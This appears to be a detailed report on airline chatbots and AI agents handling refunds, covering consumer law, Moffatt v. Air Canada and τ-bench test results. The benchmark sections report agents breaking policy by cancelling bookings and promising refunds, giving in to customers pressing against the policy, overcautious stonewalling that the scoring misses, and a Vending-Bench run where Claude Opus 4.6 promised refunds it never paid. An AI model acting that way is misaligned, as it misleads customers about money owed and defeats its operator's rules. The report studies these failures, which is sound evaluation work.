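Colorado's law on automated decisions would help passengers refused by a chatbot, but it does not cover them. After an adverse "consequential decision" by an automated system, a business must explain the decision in plain language and offer meaningful human review, according to Best Law Firms' *State AI Regulation Continues to Tighten in Utah, Iowa, Connecticut and Colorado*. Under draft regulations, a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be a sufficient explanation (MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*). The law concerns fields such as employment, housing and health care, and travel was not among the sectors DLA Piper (2026) listed from the original version.

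A federal law would avoid the preemption problem. In 2025 two US senators proposed a bill that would require call-centre agents to disclose whether they are AI and to transfer customers to a US-based call centre on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (June 2026) noted that such federal efforts had not yet succeeded.

### Is a refusal an automated decision under the GDPR?

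The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no exemption for airlines. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a refund refusal is such a decision, the passenger has a right to human review.

A chatbot that tells everybody "non-refundable tickets cannot be refunded" clearly falls outside the article because it makes no decision about any particular person, even if a passenger who reads the message gives up a valid claim. An AI agent that opens a booking, checks the fare and the reason for cancelling, and then refuses a refund has decided an individual case.

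It is harder to tell whether the refusal has a legal effect. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list cancelling a contract and denying a benefit granted by law as examples of legal effects, and refusing a statutory refund resembles the second. Small sums can be enough. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 22 of the GDPR covered automatic deductions from the earnings of drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company, because the deductions affected the drivers' contractual rights.

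An airline can counter that its refusal has no legal effect. If a company denies a debt, the debt remains and the customer can still claim it, whereas a public authority's denial of a benefit stands until someone overturns it. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions, the automatic refusal of a credit application and automated recruitment, also have heavier consequences than the loss of an €80 fare.

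The passenger's argument is strongest when the agent cancels the booking and keeps the fare, because the passenger has neither a seat nor the money. It is weakest when the agent refuses a goodwill waiver, since the passenger had no right to one. A refused statutory refund falls between the two, and I think the Ola ruling favours the passenger there.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an airline to avoid Article 22 by having an employee send the refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a person whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, Article 22 still covers a refusal when an employee routinely approves whatever the software recommends.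 The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

Airlines could still rely on an exception for automated decisions that are necessary to perform a contract, but they must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An airline that already employs people to decide refunds will struggle to show that automation is necessary, so the exception may not apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this difficulty by making it irrelevant whether a human could have made the decision. The result for passengers is much the same either way, because they can demand a human review if the exception applies, and the airline should not have automated the refusal if it doesn't.

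The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention.

### Disclosure and access to a person in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The provider is the company that supplies the system, which may be the airline's technology vendor, though an airline that puts its own name on a chatbot can also count as the provider. Knowing that a refusal came from a machine may prompt a passenger to question it, but Article 50 does not give passengers a right to reach a person.

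Since June 2026, EU law has given consumers who buy financial services online the right to ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Airline passengers have no equivalent right.

Spain has gone further than the EU. Its Law 10/2025 on customer service covers passenger transport and bars companies from making automated answers the only way to get help. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 under which businesses are responsible for their AI agents much as they are for their employees. The authority can fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court first.

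### Wrong on the first answer

No US rule requires a chatbot's first answer about a refund to be correct. The refund rules regulate what the airline pays, so if an airline cancels a flight and its chatbot wrongly says that no refund is due, the airline still complies if the money arrives by the deadline. The wrong answer does more harm when the passenger believes it and gives up the refund by accepting a replacement flight they didn't want. The Department of Transportation could still call the false statement deceptive, but it generally acts when it sees a pattern, not over a single conversation.

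The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids false statements about a consumer's rights, including the right to reimbursement, if they are likely to change what the consumer decides. In 2015 the Court of Justice applied the directive to UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer a wrong date by mistake. The court held that a single error affecting one customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company had not intended it and the customer could have found the right information elsewhere. A chatbot's false statement that a passenger is not entitled to a refund closely fits what the directive forbids.

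Even so, the directive helps only after an error has occurred and somebody has noticed it. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy in advance, but only from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or filter job applications. It does not class customer service chatbots as high-risk.

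## The Air Canada case and other documented failures

The best-known ruling on an airline chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt for a discount that the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised. Moffatt had noticed the error and had a screenshot of it. Lawyers and researchers in several countries now cite the decision, and sometimes attribute things to it that it does not contain.

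### A promise by software, a refusal by staff

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who needed to travel at once, or who had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests made after the passenger had completed the trip.

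Moffatt (the decision uses "they") also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). Nobody gave evidence about whether the employee said that passengers could not claim the discount retroactively. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

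Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the screenshot and confirmed having supplied the form and a death certificate. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

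The chatbot wrongly promised a refund, and Air Canada's staff refused the claim. Their refusal followed the airline's policy but was legally wrong, and the tribunal later held that Air Canada owed Moffatt money. Reaching a person didn't help Moffatt, since the representative had the screenshot and accepted that it was misleading, but seems to have considered only whether the bereavement policy allowed the refund.

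The passenger applied on 17 November, a day before the flight home. If the policy excluded only completed trips, the request was arguably in time for the return ticket. The tribunal did not consider this, and its decision gives only part of the policy.

### How the tribunal found negligence

The tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

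Most of the claim was easy to establish. An airline owes its customers a duty of care, and Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. Air Canada's strongest argument against reliance was that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. The tribunal answered that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also believed Moffatt's statement that they would not have flown at the last minute at full price, because Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and then pursued it for months.

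The finding of negligence has much weaker support. A company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not, because the airline did not explain why the bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Those are good reasons to say that Moffatt could trust the chatbot, but they aren't evidence of how carefully the airline had built or checked it.

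Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, suggested soon after the ruling that Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong without being negligent. On that view, an airline with good test records could win on the same facts. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests instead that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites tell people, which would make the test records irrelevant. The tribunal's remark that a chatbot is no different from a static page fits DLA Piper's reading better, since an airline that published a wrong fare on its website would be unlikely to escape liability by showing that it had proofread the page.

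### Two defences that Air Canada did not explain

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

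The phrase about a separate legal entity is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase of Air Canada's argument, although *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), like many other accounts, quotes it as the airline's defence. The airline's actual argument was broader and stranger because, taken literally, it would also free Air Canada from responsibility for its own telephone staff.

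Few lawyers dispute the tribunal's finding that Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's statements. In an email exchange among law professors titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), Kelvin Low wrote that the finding "must be correct" whatever technology a company uses to make its statements. Barry Allan guessed that Air Canada had borrowed its argument from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. Sookman traces the principle that companies are responsible for their automated systems back decades. In 1972 a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had made.

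Air Canada's other defence was that its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, excluded the claim. It described those terms but never supplied a copy, so the tribunal held that it had not proved them. The decision therefore left open whether a clause in the tariff could override a chatbot's promise. Low wondered whether the clause was an entire agreement clause, which limits a contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. Sookman noted that Air Canada had not relied on a website disclaimer either. Another airline could submit both its tariff and a disclaimer as evidence.

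The setting may partly explain Air Canada's weak defence. The tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing, and an employee represented the airline. Paul Daly pointed out in the same exchange that the tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent parties.

### Where $650.88 came from

Moffatt calculated a difference of $880.36 between the $1,640.36 paid for two tickets and the $760 that two bereavement fares at $380 each would have cost. The tribunal accepted the $380 figure because Air Canada was best placed to know the real fare and offered no other figure. But the tribunal took $380 to be the price before taxes and airport charges, and added these back because Moffatt would have had to pay them anyway.

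| | Vancouver–Toronto | Toronto–Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price Moffatt paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Total paid, as the tribunal had it | | | $1,630.36 |
| Reduced price, as the tribunal had it | $474.23 | $505.25 | $979.48 |
| Reduced price, added correctly | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |

The tribunal subtracted $979.48 from $1,630.36 and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The tribunal wrongly corrected Moffatt's own subtraction. It made two errors that each cost Moffatt $10, so by its own method the damages should have been $670.88.

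Air Canada also wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, the airline had no evidence that they had, and the tribunal made no deduction. If a passenger accepts a voucher while still disputing a refund, a tribunal may deduct it from the award.

The award was meant to put Moffatt where they would have been without the false statement. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt could have asked for the bereavement fare before flying and would probably have got it, so the lost discount is a sensible measure. The same method could give other passengers much less. Suppose someone with a $300 non-refundable ticket can't travel because of work and reads in the chat, "Cancel now and we'll refund you." They cancel, and the airline refuses to pay. Relying on the promise did them little harm, because they weren't going to travel anyway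 and the fare was already lost. To get the $300, they would have to argue that the promise itself was binding.

### Nobody knows what kind of chatbot it was

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and accounts of how it worked differ. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) treats the case as a hallucination, in which a language model states something false despite retrieving the correct page. However, Sookman later added a note to his commentary citing the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, which reported that Air Canada had not used AI to develop the chatbot.

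The magazine's version seems more likely. Moffatt's conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply, which included a link and named a form, reads like something an employee wrote in advance. If so, every passenger who reached that reply got the same wrong promise until somebody edited it. A language model, by contrast, can answer the same question correctly for 90 people and wrongly for the next, and the airline will find out only by asking it many times.

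The case is therefore poor evidence of how often language models misstate fare rules, although people often cite it for this. The technology made no difference to the tribunal's decision about who should pay. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* adds that Air Canada was liable although its chatbot took no action and "only spoke". An AI agent can do more damage because it can make the false promise and cancel the seat in the same conversation.

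### Later rulings and other countries

The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and its rulings settle only the dispute in front of it (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Other judges can still find the reasoning persuasive, and one higher court has since reached a similar result.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments. Its website chatbot had falsely told visitors that the company's two managing directors were medical specialists. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. According to the judgment, the website had never made that claim about the directors, but it had advertised specialist titles held by other doctors who worked or had worked there. The chatbot may have confused the directors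 with these doctors. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as Haerting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

Unlike Moffatt, the association sued under German unfair competition law and won an order to stop the false claims, so it did not need a customer who had lost money. A consumer group could use the same law to challenge an airline chatbot that falsely tells passengers they have no right to a refund, without first finding someone who believed it. The ruling may not last, though. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

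As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, the defence that failed in Canada and Germany. This helps only passengers who have a claim, and federal law blocks many claims against airlines. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on a Syracuse University law journal's site, suggests using apparent authority, the rule that a company is bound by an agent whom it has led customers to trust. The rule could let passengers sue over a chatbot's promise as a breach of contract, a type of claim the Supreme Court allows against airlines. But an airline whose contract bars its agents from changing the terms would reply that no reasonable customer could think the chatbot had that power.

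South African courts have not yet had such a case. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think the courts may well follow the Canadian reasoning, since South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation.

Passengers in British Columbia have lost some access to the tribunal that decided Moffatt's claim. The provincial Supreme Court held on 30 October 2025 that claims about delays, cancellations and denied boarding belong to the Canadian Transportation Agency, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes*. A non-profit group has appealed. Moffatt's claim seems to fall outside the ruling because it concerned a discount. But if an airline cancels a flight and its chatbot wrongly refuses the refund, the passenger apparently can't take that claim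 to the tribunal.

### Which errors become cases

Moffatt filed the form on time, kept a screenshot, argued by email for nearly three months and then brought a legal claim, all for less than $900. Few people would do all that, so the errors that become public are the ones that leave proof and happen to a persistent customer.

Most of the documented failures are wrongful promises, since passengers tend to accept a wrongful refusal. In one case outside the airline industry, a Canadian BMW dealership paid $5,000 extra for a used car in 2026 because of its chatbot's mistake, according to Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. The nearest case to a wrongful refusal was in April 2025, when the software company Cursor's support bot told a developer about a nonexistent policy limiting each subscription to one device, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

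Chatbots may also look worse than telephone staff because they leave a written record. View from the Wing's *Airlines Are Using AI To Manufacture Empathy Instead Of Solving Problems* notes that airline employees give out wrong information all the time, and that passengers rarely get recordings of their calls. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal could read the chatbot's exact words but had only Moffatt's account of the phone call.

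The number of reports also doesn't reveal much about the number of errors. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, found the Air Canada case in three databases, so adding up their entries would count one conversation three times. Publicity can also come late. Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, wrote that American Airlines' automated rebooking system, which is not a chatbot, had been running for three years before the well-publicised complaints about it.

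Moffatt's case proves that an airline can admit its chatbot misled a customer and still refuse to pay. But the decision gives no evidence of how many passengers Air Canada's chatbot misled about bereavement fares, which could be one or several thousand.

### Instructions sent to passengers by mistake

Other single cases involve leaked instructions, which can show how a chatbot was told to respond, something an ordinary transcript doesn't reveal. In June 2026, a Cathay Pacific passenger used the airline's chat after Typhoon Jangmi disrupted flights to Japan. The passenger's flight from Hong Kong to Okinawa, which HK Express operated under a Cathay flight number, had been cancelled. Instead of an answer, the passenger received what looked like an internal note to an AI system, with advice to "acknowledge feelings" and keep a positive tone.

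The note began "Hi, co-pilot", so Gary Leff, who writes View from the Wing, thinks a human employee pasted a request meant for an AI writing assistant into the wrong window. Many readers thought instead that a chatbot had exposed its own instructions. Leff's explanation is reasonable, though he inferred it from the wording. He complained that the note was about sounding sympathetic when the passenger needed a new flight. If he is right about the employee, the passenger had reached a person and was still about to get a reply written by a language model.

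American Airlines made a similar mistake in December 2026, in an email to a first-class passenger who had complained about a broken seat and cited federal regulations. The message opened with an instruction to acknowledge the seat, address the regulations and communicate the compensation decision "without overstating refund eligibility". Schlappig published the text in *Oops* (2026). When the passenger objected, American said Customer Relations was still reviewing the case.

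The instruction is sensible, since a broken seat doesn't clearly entitle a passenger to a refund under the US rules. But it guards only against wrongful promises. A model could follow it and still fail to mention a refund the passenger is owed. The leaked line may have been part of a longer prompt that also warned against understating what passengers can claim. Finding out which way such a system errs would require testing it on many requests whose correct answers are already known.

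## Simulated tests of airline service agents

The best-known test with fixed correct answers is the airline part of τ-bench. Sierra, which builds customer service agents for businesses, published τ-bench in June 2024, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. Other groups have since checked the answers, repeated the tasks to see whether agents stay consistent, and written versions with upset customers.

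### An invented airline

τ-bench simulates an airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and 13 tools. Six change the database, for example by cancelling a reservation or issuing a compensation certificate. The others let the agent look things up, do calculations or transfer the customer to a person. The simulated time is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, so each booking is the same age in every run.

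A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, describe who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept. Sierra's researchers wrote 50 airline tasks, tested an agent on them, and reworded them until they believed each had only one correct outcome.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for a figure the customer asked for. The agent must pass every check to get any credit. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, runs the airline test continuously and describes sample conversations in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). In one, a customer downgrades five business class reservations and asks how much this saves. GPT-4o mini changed all five correctly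 but gave the saving as $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it scored zero.

Scoring an agent by the final state of the database is quick, and nobody has to judge the conversation. But it treats all errors alike. Wrongly refusing a cancellation and wrongly granting one both leave the database in the wrong state and score zero. Two agents could therefore both score 80% while one errs against passengers and the other against the airline. An airline choosing between them would have to read the failed conversations to see the difference.

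Sierra also tested whether the agents were using the policy by taking the text away from GPT-4o. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while its score on a similar set of online shopping tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. An airline's rules are much harder to guess from common sense than a shop's.

### A request that the agent should refuse

Apart from the exceptions described earlier, such as business class tickets, the τ-bench policy lets passengers cancel "only if travel insurance is bought and the condition is met". The insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. Loyalty status makes no difference.

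In one task, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy reservation. The agent must first get the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling. It then opens the reservation and checks whether any exception allows the cancellation. The customer booked more than 24 hours ago, the airline has not cancelled the flight, the cabin isn't business class and there is no insurance, so the agent should refuse. It shouldn't transfer the customer to a person either, because the policy reserves transfers for requests the agent has no means of handling.

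OpenRouter gave this task to GPT-4o mini several times. In one run the agent opened the reservation, saw all of these facts, cancelled anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another it correctly refused, citing the 24-hour rule.

The successful run also exposes a weakness in the scoring. The correct outcome here is an unchanged database, and the program has no figure to check for. An agent would also have passed if it had stonewalled the customer, transferred them to a person at once, or promised the refund but never cancelled the booking. The task comes with a note that the agent should refuse, but OpenRouter's scoring does not check this. OpenRouter concludes that tasks of this kind inflate the scores of overcautious models.

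### The same request, many times

An agent can respond differently to the same request on different attempts, so Sierra reports pass^k as well as the average success rate. Pass^k is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. Sierra then averages these estimates over all tasks.

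Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, an average of 75%. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and only 15 of them contain no failure. Pass^4, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed, is therefore C(6,4)/C(8,4) = 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method tends to overestimate pass^4 when the 75% comes from only a few attempts. In Sierra's shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

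An airline may receive the same request thousands of times, especially when a storm closes an airport. Suppose two agents each get 75% of requests right on average. The first always handles three kinds of request correctly and always gets a fourth kind wrong, so its pass^4, the average chance of getting the same request right four times in a row, is 75%. The second has a 75% chance of getting any request right, so its pass^4 is 32%. If the four kinds are equally common, both agents give a wrong answer to about 250 of every 1,000 passengers.

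The first agent is much easier for the airline to repair because a single trial of the fourth kind of request reveals the fault. The second agent has a 75% chance of passing a single trial of any request. It also treats passengers arbitrarily, because two people with identical tickets on the same cancelled flight can get different answers, and the one who was refused might succeed by asking again.

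Pass^k stops being informative when k is large. An agent that is right 99% of the time has almost no chance of answering 1,000 identical requests correctly, though it would give only about ten passengers a wrong answer. An airline needs the average to estimate how many people will get a wrong answer, and pass^k to learn whether it can find the cause.

### When the answer key was wrong

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the conversations behind the airline scores and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Eight had ambiguous instructions, eight had errors in the database or the grading, and nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy.

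Five of those nine contradictions concern cancellations. The answer key required the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, such as a basic economy ticket that met none of the conditions. As a result, an agent failed the task if it correctly refused and passed if it wrongly agreed. The researchers found such tasks partly because more capable models failed them more often than weaker ones.

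Kirgis and colleagues then dropped the 25 faulty tasks and scored 13 models again. Average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the low original scores were partly due to errors in the test, not just to agents failing to follow fare rules.

Researchers at Amazon had already audited the same tasks in 2025 and flagged 24 of them. The two lists share 20 tasks, so careful readers with the policy in front of them disagreed about nine of the 50. Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the tasks. Both caught nearly all the faulty ones, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound, and Claude flagged nine. An airline could use a model in a similar way to search its refused requests for mistakes, but a person would have to check the results.

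### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, GPT-4o scored highest on the airline tasks, averaging 35.2%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 34.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 10.8%. By 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's τ²-bench airline table with 80.0%, followed by Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 77.9%, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash scored 75.8%. A conversation cost 39 cents with GPT-5.1 and less than one cent with GLM 5.3 Flash.

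GPT-5.1 was a year old by then, so its lead is weak evidence of which company has the strongest model. Of the 141 entries in the table, 28 scored between 76% and 80%, and a model's score often varies by two or three points from run to run. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare companies that host the same model, because a model can do better with one host than with another. It also warns that the tasks are public and may be in the models' training data, although an agent that has seen a task must still carry it out step by step.

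Sierra corrected the airline, shopping and telecoms tasks for τ³-bench, largely on the basis of outside audits such as Amazon's, and added two harder tests. In June 2026, the *TAU3-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, listed only four models, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro first at 72.9%.

In one of the new tests, the agent works for an invented bank and has to find the rules in 698 documents instead of a single policy text. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, the success rate was still only 40%, so finding the right documents was just part of the problem. An airline's rules are more like the bank's than like the single policy in the original test. Delta, for example, has two pages that conflict on changing a basic economy ticket.

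The other new test is for voice agents. It has 278 tasks from the airline, shopping and telecoms sets, with customers who interrupt, speak with accents or call from noisy places. In Sierra's tests, voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 26% and 38% of the tasks, while text agents that reason before replying completed about 85%. Many calls failed at the start, when the agent misheard a letter in a name or confirmation code and could not identify the customer. In some calls, the agent didn't hear the customer agree to a cancellation. According to *τ-Voice*, the paper on this test, the agent rather than the simulated caller was responsible for 79–90% of the failures. An airline can't assume that an AI phone agent will do as well as its chatbot.

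### Consistency, rule-breaking and confidence

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how dependable agents are apart from how often they succeed. The team, at Princeton University, kept the 26 airline tasks in which Amazon's audit had found no fault and ran each one five times. The 15 entries in the study came from three companies:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 at two settings, o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo.
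- **Google:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5.
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Haiku versions of Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.

The team also keeps an online dashboard, which covered 13 agents in March 2026. The best score on the 26 sound tasks was 83.1% (108 of 130 runs), according to Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On all 50 original tasks, the best score was 58.8%, according to Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*. The best score on the original answer key had risen by about 24 points since GPT-4o. Leaving out the faulty tasks added about 24 more, though some of that gain may be because the discarded tasks were harder as well as faulty.

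Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The best agent on the dashboard averaged 0.77 over the 26 tasks, and the others ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

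The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The best agent kept 93% of its accuracy, and the weakest kept 74%. This matters for airlines because passengers phrase refund requests in many ways.

The team scored rule compliance separately so that a good average could not hide rare but serious violations. A language model checked each conversation for four problems: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. The best agent committed no violations in 98% of runs, and the worst in 67%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

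The best agent failed 17% of its runs but broke a rule in only 2%, so most of its failures involved no violation. An agent can fail without breaking a rule by, for example, refusing a cancellation that the policy allows. None of the four checks clearly covers wrongful refusals. The 98% compliance rate therefore reflects the risk to the airline more than the risk to passengers.

After each task, the researchers asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded. Calibration compares this stated confidence with the actual success rate. The best agent scored 0.93, meaning the two differed by about seven percentage points on average. Discrimination measures whether an agent was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Given one successful and one failed run picked at random, the best agent would have been more confident about the successful one 68% of the time, compared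 with 50% for guessing.

An agent that succeeds on 83% of tasks and reports 83% confidence after each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which runs failed. An airline that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs an agent with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence tends to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination ranged from 0.42 to 0.75 across the 13 agents, and five did worse than guessing. The best-performing agent had only 22 failures, so its score of 0.68 is a rough estimate. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination on these tasks had generally improved in recent models.

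### Impatient and upset customers

Most customers in the original test are polite and patient, unlike many passengers with a cancelled flight. In 2025 He and colleagues gave simulated customers traits such as impatience and confusion, and found that impatient customers confused the agents (*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*). *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, October 2026) went further, with 580 tasks in ten fields, 70 of them for an airline.

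Each simulated customer has one of 22 emotions, such as annoyance, dread, disappointment or relief. The researchers also vary how polite, hurried and trusting the customer is. The mood stays the same throughout a conversation, but the customer reacts to what the agent does. A customer can end the conversation after answering too many needless questions, and the agent then fails even if it was about to solve the problem.

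Singh and colleagues tried each task three times and reported pass^3. These were the best airline results among the models that the researchers had not trained themselves:

| Model | Airline tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30.0% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (thinking) | 22.9% |
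| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 20.0% |

The study also covered two MiniMax models and several smaller Qwen models, but no Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so its results don't show how the models that lead most other rankings would perform with angry passengers.

The scores also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. The table's figures come from conversations with a Qwen model as the customer. When GLM-5.2 played the customer on the same tasks, GLM-5.3's pass^3 over all ten fields rose from 31.7% to 66.5%. The main results also include no calm customers making the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from emotion and how much from the tasks, which need about twice as many tool calls as those in the original τ-bench.

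More empathy did not reliably help. Agents that replied with empathy asked more follow-up questions, and most groups of models succeeded less often with fearful customers when they showed it. With sad customers, empathy went with small gains in several cases. These are correlations, and the agents may have shown more empathy in conversations that were already going badly. Still, the results give some support to Gary Leff's complaint about the Cathay Pacific note, which dwelt on the passenger's feelings when the passenger needed a new flight.

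Some customers also press or mislead agents into concessions. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents with similar pass^5 scores can differ widely in how often they give in, so an airline has to measure that separately.

### Refunds promised and not paid

In the τ-bench tasks, the agent has a policy to follow and nothing to gain from keeping a customer's money. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, the agent has a motive to keep it, because a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is told to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that, in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund customers and then did not pay them.

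An airline probably wouldn't tell its chatbot to maximise profit above all else, but it might judge the chatbot by how little it pays out in refunds, or train it on conversations that ended without a payment. Either could lead the chatbot to behave the same way. The passenger would leave the chat believing the refund was coming, like the thousands who used Southwest's faulty refund website.

If an agent promised a refund but never issued it, τ-bench would count this as a failure only if the policy required the refund, because the database would then be missing an expected entry. To catch other false promises, a test has to compare what the agent told the customer with what it did.

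### What a simulated airline leaves out

Simulated customers make mistakes that passengers wouldn't. *τ²-Bench* found an error rate of 40% among the simulated customers in the shopping tasks, with critical errors in 12%. OpenRouter, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, reports that the model sometimes ends the conversation too early or reveals its hidden instructions.

Simulated customers are also easier to serve in one respect, because their instructions tell them what they want and allow only one right outcome. A real passenger may not know what they are owed, or even that the airline has moved the flight. These simulations also can't show whether a real person would object or give up after a wrongful refusal, since a simulated customer has no fare to lose.

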